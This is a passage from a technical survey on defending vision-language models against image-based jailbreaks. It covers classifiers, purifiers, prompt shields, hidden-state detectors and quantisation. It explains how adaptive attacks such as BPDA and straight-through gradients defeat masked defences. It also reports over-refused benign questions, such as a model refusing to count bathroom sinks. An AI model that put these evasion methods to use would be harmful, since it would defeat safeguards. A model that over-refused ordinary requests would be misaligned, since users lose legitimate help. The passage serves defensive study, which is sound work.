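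Preference training and adversarial training overlap. SafeMLLM's contrastive term is very close to the loss in direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training that also compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. In effect, SafeMLLM trains the model to prefer refusals while under attack. Chen and colleagues recommend the same combination in their survey, which they call adversarially augmented preference alignment.

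Preferences can also be used to train the vision encoder. Malik and colleagues tested AdPO, which teaches an encoder to favour correct outputs on clean images and reject those caused by adversarial ones. It did better than Robust CLIP on clean images and under attack, but both methods remained weak against the strongest attack. Changing the training loss apparently did not remove the limit that comes from keeping the encoder close to CLIP.

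Another approach is to have the model reason about safety before it answers. In the example of the neighbour's door, it would work out what the picture shows and what the user is asking, then what the two mean together. This should help most with implicit attacks, where neither the picture nor the text looks harmful on its own. In *SURE*, Gou, Dong and colleagues examined the simplest version, a prompt that tells the model to reason about safety. It gave some protection against jailbreaks, but the model still could not distinguish certain situations and refused much more often. This shows that telling a model to think about danger does not teach it to recognise danger, but it does not show whether a model trained to reason would have the same problem.

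An attacker with the weights could also optimise an image to make the model more likely to interpret the request as harmless in its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning gives the model more chances to detect a problem, but every word of that reasoning depends on the same image vectors as the answer.

### Over-refusal after safety training

A model trained on refusals can learn to refuse harmless questions. Yin and colleagues showed this by removing the utility loss from SafeMLLM. One of the resulting models refused to say how many sinks were in a bathroom and mentioned safety and well-being. When asked whether a person on skis was standing or walking, it warned about harm to the environment. GPT-4 Turbo scored the larger models' answers to 100 ordinary questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Without the utility loss, the average score fell from 6.8 to 2.1 on MiniGPT-4 and from 7.3 to 2.0 on InstructBLIP,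 but only from 7.5 to 7.3 on LLaVA.

SafeMLLM with the utility loss lowered the total MM-Vet score of only one of the six models, the smaller InstructBLIP, and by less than a point. VLGuard reduced the total from 32.2 to 30.1 on the smaller LLaVA and from 36.0 to 32.9 on the larger one. The smaller LLaVA's score for writing answers fell further, from 20.5 to 14.2. These drops are moderate but hard to reconcile with the phrase "almost no cost" in the VLGuard paper's title.

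Neither test is likely to reveal the most important kind of over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. MM-Vet measures recognition, reading, arithmetic and similar skills, and the 100 ordinary questions came from the same collection as the harmless questions in SafeMLLM's training. A model could do well on both and still refuse to tell a nurse what the label on a medicine bottle says about overdoses. To measure this, a tester should give the model such requests and report the share it refuses (the false positive rate), rather than rely on the average quality of its answers to everyday questions.

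## Screening what goes in and what comes out

Quantisation and adversarial training both change the model. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check the image and text before it runs, its internal state during processing, or its answer before the user sees it.

The main argument for this approach is that models are much better at recognising harmful answers than at refusing to write them. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They gave five MLLMs 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset, each stated openly in text and paired with a harmless picture. Four of the five models, including LLaVA-1.5, gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five almost always gave harmless answers. The researchers then collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5, half of them harmful, and asked the models to classify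 them as harmful or harmless. LLaVA-1.5 classified over 95% correctly, and including the picture made little difference.

Screening also works with a model whose weights the developer cannot change, such as one rented from another company. Inputs that pass the checks get the same answers as before, and the developer can update a check in an afternoon when a new attack appears. On a hosted service, attackers cannot remove the checks or compute gradients through them. They can do both with an open model, so the case for screening is much weaker there.

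### Classifying the picture

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, to judge pictures against a written policy. The default policy has nine categories, such as "weapons or substance abuse", and lists what each one allows and forbids. Each model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short reason. To teach the models to follow the policy, Helff and colleagues took pictures labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit their category, and changed the label to safe.

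On 824 test examples, the larger LlavaGuard model caught 91% of the unsafe pictures, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 45% for OpenAI's moderation model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures, was also 91%, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. The comparison favours LlavaGuard because its training examples came from the same collection as the test examples and used the same categories.

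A written policy can separate safe from unsafe images of the same kind of object, which a list of forbidden objects cannot do. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, it assigned about 36,000 to the category of weapons and substances but rated only 11,000 of those unsafe. LlavaGuard may also have been applying its policy correctly when it blocked just 8% of the alcohol pictures in the comparison with Q-MLLM, since a glass of beer does not in itself show substance abuse.

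If a children's app forbids alcohol in its policy, its image classifier might still let pictures of alcohol through. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers on the same pictures under different rules and found that they often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow the changed policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tries to fix this by training a model in two stages, first to recognise what is unsafe in a picture and then to apply a policy to it. The paper reports better results across policies than earlier fine-tuning methods.

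The smaller LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. The total delay can be much longer, because the classifier is a second vision-language model that must process a long policy. In *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a 500% increase in response time when they put LlavaGuard in front of LLaVA-1.5.

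Their own method, SafeCLIP, avoids the second model by using the CLS vector, which LLaVA's encoder computes anyway. CLIP can compare a picture with a description of harmful content without further training. SafeCLIP works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the developer writes five short descriptions for each of eight categories, seven harmful and one neutral. CLIP's text encoder turns each description into a vector.
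2. When a picture arrives, SafeCLIP maps its CLS vector into the same space and computes its similarity to every description.
3. It converts the similarities into a probability for each category.
4. If any harmful category has a probability above 0.6, it adds an instruction to the user's question, telling the model to refuse if the picture is harmful.

With $s_c^k$ for the similarity between the picture and description $k$ of category $c$, the probability is

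$$p(c)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\exp(100\,s_c^k)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(100\,s_{c'}^k)}$$

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to the knife descriptions, 0.23 to the neutral ones and much less to the rest, the probability of "knife" is about 88%.

SafeCLIP increased response time by 7.2% on neutral pictures and reduced it by 5.7% on harmful ones, because refusals are short. The fourth step seems to be its weak point. In a separate classification test, SafeCLIP recognised 97.9% of alcohol pictures and 89.5% of insulting gestures, but the complete defence stopped only 55.5% and 62.3%. The two tests used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to have answered despite many of the warnings. Zhao and colleagues suggest returning a fixed refusal instead.

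SafeCLIP looks for harmful subjects in pictures, and its developers tested it only on unmodified pictures of such subjects. An adversarially optimised photograph of a panda contains no harmful subject. Like Q-MLLM's detector, SafeCLIP also judges the picture without considering the user's question.

### Cleaning or altering the picture

A purifier slightly changes every incoming picture, for instance by blurring it, compressing it, or adding noise and then removing it with another network. The changes are meant to break any finely tuned pixel pattern an attacker has optimised, without having to detect it, while keeping the picture recognisable.

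An attacker who knows how the purifier works can look for patterns that survive it. For example, if he raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers its neighbour by 8, averaging the two cancels the change. But if he raises a block of ten by ten pixels by 8 levels, the inside of the block stays 8 levels too high after neighbouring pixels are averaged. Random alterations make such patterns harder to find, because the attacker needs a picture that works under most of the possible alterations.

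Smoothing runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a picture and combines the results. With an image classifier, the developer can take a majority vote. Written answers are harder to combine, since two good descriptions of a photograph may share few words. Smoothing over ten copies also requires ten runs of the model.

JailGuard makes randomly altered copies of an input and raises an alarm if the model's answers to them differ a great deal, on the theory that a fragile attack will succeed on some copies and fail on others. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that JailGuard caught 86% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6 but also flagged 35% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL it caught 64% and flagged 52%. It missed some attacks because they succeeded on every copy, so the answers agreed. It also raised false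 alarms because some of its alterations rotate the picture, which can change the right answer to a harmless question. JailGuard is also slow, taking 15 to 21 seconds per input in tests by Liang, Xu and colleagues (*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

Cleaning an image offers little protection when the attacker writes or illustrates the request in it. In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues consider purifiers much less effective against such images than against optimised pixels, because the harm lies in the image's meaning rather than in small changes to its pixels. A purifier that preserves ordinary text, such as a street sign, will also preserve a written request.

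### Checking the text

Even a filter that reads only text can help defend against adversarial images. In attacks such as ImgJP, the harmful request is in plain text, and the optimised pixels cannot affect a classifier that reads only that text. The attacker then has to disguise the request as well. Gou and colleagues' results with VLSafe also suggest that text alone can be enough to identify a harmful request, since the models refused nearly all the requests once the images were removed.

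Another kind of text filter looks for improbable wording. It runs a small language model over the prompt and computes the perplexity, which for tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right)$$

The perplexity is 20 if the small model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1/5,000, as it might for a gibberish suffix from GCG. A threshold between the two would block the suffix with very little computation. It would also block some harmless inputs, such as serial numbers or unusual code, and miss attacks in fluent language, such as AutoDAN and nested fiction.

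When the request is written in the picture, the developer can extract the words with text-recognition software and pass them to the same filter. The version of FigStep that splits a request into harmless-looking pieces was a response to this kind of check. When the picture contains no writing, as in the example of the neighbour's front door, a check has to consider the picture and the question together.

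### Defensive instructions in the prompt

AdaShield adds instructions to the prompt and needs no access to the model's weights. The basic version is a fixed paragraph that tells the model to examine the picture for harmful text or objects, consider the picture and the request together, reply with an apology if the content is harmful, and otherwise carry out the request.

The last two parts both mattered. The success rate of illustrated requests rose from 16% to 75% when Wang and colleagues told CogVLM to refuse but did not specify the apology. Leaving out the sentence about carrying out harmless requests lowered CogVLM's score on MM-Vet, the test of general ability, from 45.9 to 14.3.

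The adaptive version of AdaShield uses a second language model to write better instructions. This model receives a request that got through, the instructions that failed and the target model's harmful answer, and it revises the instructions until the target model refuses. AdaShield keeps the instructions that also work on other requests. For each new input, it finds the most similar stored attack by comparing CLIP vectors and adds the instructions that stopped that attack. If no stored attack is similar enough, it adds nothing.

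| Model | Defence | Illustrated requests (ASR) | FigStep (ASR) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 67.7% | 87.2% | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fixed instructions | 20.6% | 35.6% | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Adaptive instructions | 15.4% | 22.3% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 71.8% | 62.7% | 50.0 |
| CogVLM | Fixed instructions | 9.1% | 0% | 45.9 |
| CogVLM | Adaptive instructions | 1.4% | 0% | 51.0 |
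| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 23.9% | 3.3% | 14.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Fixed instructions | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Adaptive instructions | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |

These attack success rates come from a GPT judge. Wang and colleagues also counted successes by searching the answers for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", which makes AdaShield look more effective because its instructions ask for those words. On LLaVA-1.5, the adaptive version allowed 10.5% of FigStep's attacks by the keyword count and 22.3% by the judge's.

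The fixed instructions stopped every attack on MiniGPT-v2 but made the model almost useless. The adaptive version avoids this mainly by adding no instructions to questions that do not resemble a stored attack. Most MM-Vet questions do not, so the benchmark mostly measures the model without the defence. Answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects would probably suffer more. For example, one set of stored instructions requires the model to begin every reply to a financial question with an apology and to offer no suggestions, which would also deny help to someone who asks how to read a bank statement.

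Zhao and colleagues found that changing the wording of instructions of this kind changed how often LLaVA-1.5 refused to describe pictures, but did not help it tell harmful pictures from neutral ones. With one wording, the model refused to describe 84.9% of the harmful pictures and 86.7% of the neutral ones. With two milder wordings, the rates were 36.4% and 34.0%, then 10.5% and 11.2%.

AdaShield is designed only for written and illustrated requests. Its instructions offer no obvious protection against an attacker who knows them and has the model's weights, because that attacker could optimise an adversarial image with the instructions already in the prompt.

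### Detecting attacks in the hidden states

A detector can also use the model's hidden states. An attack that makes the final layers produce a compliant answer may still leave signs of a harmful request in the middle layers. Such a detector can stop the attack before the model generates any text, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run it.

Representational contrastive scoring (RCS) compares each new input with known harmful and harmless examples. Its developers first looked for the layers in which the two groups are farthest apart, using pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. The best layers were near the middle. From the chosen layer, RCS takes the hidden state at the last position of the input, and a small trained network compresses it from about 4,000 numbers to 256. In the version called KCD, the score is

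$$s(x)=\|z-z^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)}\|_2-\|z-z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)}\|_2$$

Here $z$ is the compressed vector, scaled to length 1, and $z_{(50)}$ is its fiftieth-nearest neighbour among the examples of each kind. A high score means the input is closer to the harmful examples. The other version, MCD, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each collection of examples and measures the input's distance to the nearest distribution, adjusted for that collection's spread.

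The harmful examples are included to prevent false alarms on inputs that are harmless but unfamiliar. JailDAM, an earlier detector, learned only what harmless inputs look like and flagged anything unfamiliar. When its test included harmless inputs from new fields, such as questions about medical scans, its precision fell from 95% to 57%, so 43% of its alarms were false.

The test of RCS mixed text and image attacks, including a type absent from the training data. The table shows averages over 20 runs for KCD and MCD, each in its best layer. HiddenDetect is an earlier method that also uses hidden states.

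| Detector | LLaVA-1.6: attacks caught | LLaVA-1.6: FPR | Qwen2.5-VL: attacks caught | Qwen2.5-VL: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCD | 94.1% | 10.1% | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | 97.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| JailGuard | 86.0% | 35.3% | 64.1% | 51.9% |

RCS is much better than the older detectors, but a public assistant that blocked 10% to 24% of harmless questions would be unusable. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks. The RCS paper argues that the increase would be small, because MCD has an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA-1.6. The AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it averages over all thresholds, a high value does not guarantee good detection at the strict threshold a public service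 would need.

RCS adds only 4% to 5.5% to the time the model takes to process the input. Its main failure was on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, where each turn is fairly harmless alone. Both versions missed these attacks when the training data had no examples of them, and improved sharply after 5 to 10 examples. RCS can therefore adapt quickly to a new attack, but only after someone has noticed it.

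Liang and colleagues tried to detect attacks without training on examples of them. Their method, Learning to Detect, trains a simple classifier for each layer of the model on 100 plainly harmful and 100 harmless inputs. Each classifier estimates the probability that an input is unsafe, and the method keeps only the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate. The probabilities from these layers form a list, $S$. A separate network, trained on the lists from 320 harmless inputs, compresses $S$ and rebuilds it as $\hat S$. This network rebuilds only lists similar to those it was trained on well, so the detector flags an input if the error $\|\hat S-S\|_2^2$ is large.

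The classifiers generally gave attacked inputs probabilities between those of harmless and openly harmful inputs, so the attacks only partly disguised the dangerous requests. On three models, including Qwen2.5-VL, the average AUROC over five attacks was 0.9999, and detection took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input.

This result depends partly on the choice of harmless inputs. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with questions from another collection, the averages fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest value for any attack was 0.891. In the RCS experiments, a detector that measured only the distance to known harmless examples reached 0.994 when all the harmless inputs came from one collection. A detector can do well on such a test by learning what distinguishes the collections, such as the style of the questions, instead of recognising harm.

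The adversarial image also affects these detectors, because it helps determine the hidden states. An attacker with the weights could search for pixels that make the model comply while keeping the hidden states close to those of harmless inputs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover such attacks.

### Checking the answer

A check on the answer does not depend on how the attacker obtained it. ECSO, the method in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, uses the model's own ability to recognise harmful answers:

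1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture in words, with the user's question in view so that the description includes the relevant details.
4. The model answers the question again from the description, without the picture, and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

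The last step removes the image vectors, so the text-based refusal training can work normally. Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 categories. For requests written in the picture, it raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5 from 48% to 90%. For pictures that combined an illustration with writing, the share rose from 49% to 86%. (The paper prints starting averages of about 32%, but its results for the individual categories give 48% and 49%, which also match the gains it reports.)

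The ECSO tests covered eight categories and left out the other five because language models did badly on those even without pictures. This reflects ECSO's main limit, which is that it can restore a refusal only if the language model would have refused the same request in text. Among the eight categories, results for pornography improved only from 70% to 76% for the combined pictures.

Zhao and colleagues found that ECSO added 25% to the response time for neutral pictures and 210% for harmful ones, and had a false positive rate of 10.7%. A false positive is less serious here than with a filter that refuses outright, because the user still gets an answer, though it is based on a description of the picture that may leave out a detail.

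By default, the model still sees the picture when it judges its own answer, so an attacker could optimise the picture to influence the judgement too. Leaving the picture out at this step may be a simple precaution, since the models in Gou and colleagues' sorting test judged answers about as well without it.

*MLLM-Protector* (2024) screens answers with two separate models. A harm detector checks each answer once, and if it finds harm, the second model, a detoxifier, rewrites the answer. Larger detectors were more accurate, but the gains diminished quickly with size, so the check can use little compute.

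Tests of MLLM-Protector have produced contradictory results. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) reports that it reduced the success rate of attacks on LLaVA from 77% to 0% for illegal activity and from 67% to 8% for fraud, but only from 53% to 42% for pornography. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of attack on LLaVA-1.5 and found that the defence barely reduced the success rate, from 68% to 65%. In their test, the harm detector recognised only 4% of the harmful answers about pornography. In the Q-MLLM experiments, MLLM-Protector withstood 83% of these attacks. Differences in model versions and judges may explain some of the disagreement, but a developer would have to test the detector on their own model's answers before relying on it.

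*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) checks both the picture and the answer. It first uses CLIP to compare the picture with a text that lists common kinds of unsafe content. After the model has answered, a reward model (a network trained to score answers by human preferences) rates how safe and useful the answer is. ETA makes the model start again only if both checks find a problem. The new answer begins with a fixed opening, such as "As an AI assistant", and the model writes several candidates for each sentence, from which ETA keeps the safest and most useful. The opening alone was not enough, because the model often refused at first and then gave harmful content after a word like "However".

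ETA reduced the share of unsafe answers by 87.5% on attacks that combine pictures and text. Ding and colleagues require both the picture check and the reward model to raise an alarm because this gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, but an attacker therefore has to get past only one of them. In the Q-MLLM experiments, ETA withstood 96% of ImgJP attacks with a budget of 8/255, even though a harmful typed request with an ordinary-looking adversarial image ought to pass, since the picture shows nothing unsafe. The picture check probably flags many harmless-looking pictures, in which case the outcome depends mostly on the reward model.

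In a test relevant to quantisation, they also replaced each image vector with the most similar word vector from the language model's vocabulary, and the share of unsafe answers fell by 7%. They take this as direct evidence that continuous image vectors get past refusal training. The effect is small, and some of it may come from the model no longer understanding the request, because the replacement discards much of the picture.

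### Filters from model developers

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) presents a classifier from Meta that checks the user's text and image together before the main model runs, and can then check the answer. In principle, it can catch a request whose harm depends on the combination of text and image, which a filter for either alone would miss.

In LlavaGuard's tests, however, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 0.6% of the unsafe pictures. Helff and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable for judging images, but note that Meta built it for conversations. A photograph of a gun with no question attached contains no harmful request, so calling it safe may be reasonable. A service that wants to keep certain pictures out therefore needs a different filter from one that wants to stop harmful requests.

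Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the answer is checked only at the end, the user has either already seen any harmful part or has to wait for the whole text. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream checks the answer as it appears and stops it once it becomes unsafe. According to the RCS paper, this kind of monitoring is more accurate but takes more computation.

When the model acts as an agent, these filters can block a screenshot that shows violence, but planted instructions that look harmless on their own contain nothing the filters screen for.

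### Combining checks

Developers can run several checks and block an input if any of them raises an alarm. The benefit depends on whether the checks fail on the same attacks. For two checks, A and B,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{A misses})\times P(\text{B misses}\mid\text{A misses})$$

Suppose A stops 80 of 100 attacks and B stops 70. The number that get past both can be anything from 0 to 20:

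| Overlap between the failures | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| B misses everything that A misses | 20 |
| The failures are independent | 6 |
| No attack gets past both | 0 |

In the first case, B adds only false alarms. If A wrongly blocks 3% of harmless inputs and B blocks 4%, together they block between 4% and 7%. ETA's rule requires both checks to raise an alarm. This lowers false alarms to at most 3%, but the checks then stop at most 70 attacks, and only 56 if their failures are independent.

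SafeCLIP does better on knives and LlavaGuard on insulting gestures, so using both should help, although Zhao and colleagues report only the rates for each category and not whether the two missed the same pictures. SafeCLIP and ETA's picture check probably overlap more, since both use CLIP to compare the picture with descriptions of harm. Adding a text filter to an image filter is more promising against optimised pixels, because the picture never reaches the text filter.

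Even if the input and output screens fail independently, a test on a fixed set of 100 attacks overestimates their protection if the attacker can keep trying, because he can make variations of the six that got through.

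## Whether quantisation stops an attacker who adapts to it

Zhao and colleagues defend Q-MLLM's patch codebook with an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To jailbreak a model with optimised pixels, an attacker needs a gradient that runs from the answer back to the pixels.
2. A quantiser has no gradient.
3. The attacker therefore cannot optimise the image.

The premise about the attacker is roughly right, because searches without a gradient usually take many more runs of the model. The premise about the quantiser is true only of the exact gradient, and an attacker can use any direction that tends to make the image more effective. The right way to test whether some approximation of the gradient supplies such a direction is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the weights,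 so their claim covers adaptive attacks too.

### The substitute gradient

Let $h$ stand for the patch vectors of an image $X$, $q$ for the codes that replace them, and $L$ for the attacker's loss. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial q}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial X}$$

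The left factor describes how the language model responds to its input, and the right factor describes how the encoder responds to the pixels. Both are smooth and easy to compute. The middle factor, which comes from the quantiser, is zero inside a cell, so the whole product is zero. The straight-through estimator replaces this factor with the identity, as if the codes moved exactly as the vectors do, so an attacker can use the other two factors again.

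In the toy codebook with the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose that the model becomes more compliant as the first number of the code rises. The attacker starts at (0.30, 0.10). The exact gradient is zero, but the straight-through estimator points to the right. If he moves 0.06 in that direction at every step, this happens:

| Step | Vector | Code | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
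| 1 | (0.36, 0.10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.10) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The vector was approaching the boundary during all three steps, although anyone watching only the score would have thought the attack had failed.

The estimator can also mislead. Suppose the score is $a-2a^2$, where $a$ is the first number of the code. At (0, 0) the slope is 1, so the estimator again points to the right. But the score falls from 0 to −1 at (1, 0), and the slope there points back to the left. The vector would cross the boundary back and forth without gain. The estimator uses the slope at the current code, which may be a poor guide to the score at a distant code. Wide spacing between codes could therefore hinder an attacker even though the missing gradient does not.

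Zhao and colleagues also attribute some of the protection to the stop-gradient operation. A white-box attacker can bypass this too, because he runs the software on his own machine and can delete the instruction.

### Image classifiers that hid their gradients

Researchers defending image classifiers had the same dispute years earlier. A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does not remove the inputs that fool the model, so it looks robust until someone finds a way around the missing gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, all accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial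 training, and their claims held up.

The main tool was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a generalisation of the straight-through estimator. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the defence returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the identity function is a good enough approximation and BPDA reduces to the straight-through estimator. Each step is less accurate than with an exact gradient, so the attack usually needs more steps.

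One of the defeated defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles quantisation. It rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and writes the level as a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient attacks would not work on such an input, so its inventors devised a special attack for it. Under that attack, with a budget of about 8/255, their classifier was still 50% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues approximated each sharp step with a ramp, and the accuracy fell to 0%.

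Thermometer encoding did worse still when its inventors combined it with adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the model did not become robust to strong ones. Adversarially training a quantised model with a poor substitute gradient could have the same effect.

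Another defence, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean pictures, much as a codebook of image patches would, but chooses the patches partly at random. It was one of several transformations tested as defences, and the best of them had kept accuracy above 60%. An attack that used BPDA and averaged over the random choices reduced that transformation's accuracy to 0%.

Some adaptive attacks succeeded only partly. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the network can produce pictures that fool the classifier, but their attack on the complete defence succeeded only 45% of the time. Restricting the possible inputs can thus make harmful ones harder to find, even if some remain.

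### How far apart the codes have to be

Thermometer encoding uses the same levels for every collection of pictures, while Q-MLLM learns its codes from data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether codes fitted to the data would do better. They built a codebook of pixel colours from the training pictures, replaced every pixel with the nearest code, and attacked the result with BPDA. Their smooth imitation is a weighted average of all the codes $c_1,\dots,c_k$:

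$$g(x)=\frac{\sum_{t} c_t\, e^{-\alpha\|x-c_t\|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha\|x-c_t\|}}$$

Near codes get more weight than far ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much more. When $\alpha$ is very large, $g$ is the same as real quantisation. With the toy codebook and $\alpha=5$, the vector (0.30, 0.10) becomes about (0.12, 0.04), and (0.45, 0.10) becomes about (0.36, 0.04). The real quantiser returns (0, 0) for both, so only the output of $g$ shows that the vector moved.

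The table shows some results for classifiers that Chen and colleagues retrained on the discretised pictures, just as Zhao and colleagues trained their language model on codes. The attacker could change each pixel by 30% of its range on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Pictures | Codes | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No quantisation | 99.2% | 0% |
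| MNIST | 2 | 99.2% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | No quantisation | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.7% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 81.6% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 68.5% | 46.7% |

Quantisation gave excellent protection on MNIST with no drawback, because nearly all pixels in these images are close to black or white. The colours in photographs don't form separate groups like this, so a small codebook distorts them, and a large one has codes so close together that a slight change moves a pixel from one to another. Quantisation still helped on CIFAR-10, by more than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests, but the gains mostly disappeared when the classifier already had adversarial training. Under a stronger attack of 8/255, such a classifier kept 45.5% accuracy without any codes and 46.6% with 300 codes and retraining.

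Chen and colleagues also derived a condition under which no attack can change a code. If an attacker can move a vector $h$ by at most $r$, its nearest code $e_1$ stays the nearest as long as every other code $e_j$ satisfies

$$\|h-e_j\|-\|h-e_1\|\ \ge\ 2r$$

In the toy codebook, (0.30, 0.10) is 0.316 from the nearest code and 0.707 from the next. Half the difference is 0.195, so no push of that size or less can change the code, whatever method the attacker uses. On MNIST, this kind of reasoning proved that 96.4% of the test pictures would keep their correct label under any change of up to 10% of the pixel range. For changes of up to 30%, the proof covered only 4.3% of the pictures. For the median CIFAR-10 picture with 300 codes, the attacker could reach about $300^{276}$ discretised pictures, far too many to check.

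They expect the argument to extend from single pixels to patches. It does not settle the case of Q-MLLM, whose codes stand for learned vectors. Training pulls those vectors towards the codes and might separate them better than the colours in photographs are separated. Applying the condition to Q-MLLM requires knowing $r$, the furthest that a given pixel change can move a patch vector. But CLIP's encoder lies between the pixels and the vectors, and nobody has a useful upper limit on how much a transformer of that size can amplify a change.

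### Jailbreak images for Chameleon

Rando and colleagues ran the most direct test of quantisation against jailbreaks. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, whose language model receives images only as tokens. They trained a two-layer network, called a tokenizer shortcut, as a smooth approximation of the quantisation step. The embedding version turns each of the 1,024 image vectors directly into an input vector for the language model. The one-hot version assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the language model receives the average of the token vectors weighted by these probabilities.

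They then optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests. They tested each image twice, once with the shortcut still in place and once with Chameleon's real tokenizer:

| Shortcut used in the search | ASR with the shortcut | ASR with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding version | 70.0% | 0% |
| One-hot version | 71.3% | 47.5% |

With the shortcut in place, Chameleon takes continuous vectors just as an adapter model does, so the figures in the middle column do not measure attacks on a quantised model. The relevant figure is 47.5%, which means that 38 of the 80 requests succeeded through the real tokenizer, compared with 2 when there was no attack.

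The 0% result is good evidence for part of Zhao and colleagues' case, because it shows that an attacker who ignores the codebook can fail completely. The embedding version lets the search use input vectors that correspond to no token, and quantisation removed everything the search had gained from them. The one-hot version keeps the search closer to real tokens, since every input is a mixture of them, which is probably why two thirds of its successes survived quantisation.

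An attacker could very likely do better than 47.5%. Rando and colleagues seem to have used the shortcut to compute both the output and the gradient, so their search never used the real tokenizer's output. Athalye and colleagues had already tried this approach on two of the defences they attacked. It was useless against one, and against the other it was many times less effective than BPDA, which keeps the real defence in the forward pass.

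The attack's success also depended heavily on a setting that controls how evenly the one-hot version spreads its probabilities. Rando and colleagues tried six values. Through the real tokenizer, the attack succeeded 47.5% of the time at the best value, 36% and 24% at two others, 8% at a fourth, and 0% at the remaining two. A tester who had tried only one of those last two values would have concluded that Chameleon's tokenizer stops optimised images entirely.

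Even so, the images worked only on the model they were made for. None succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, and on LLaVA-1.6 they raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10.0% at most. Suffixes from GCG, the text attack that searches for token substitutions, transferred better, reaching a 41.3% success rate on LLaVA-1.6. An attacker without the weights therefore gains little from these images. Quantisation is not the reason, because other researchers have found the same with adapter models.

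### The cost of attacking images and text

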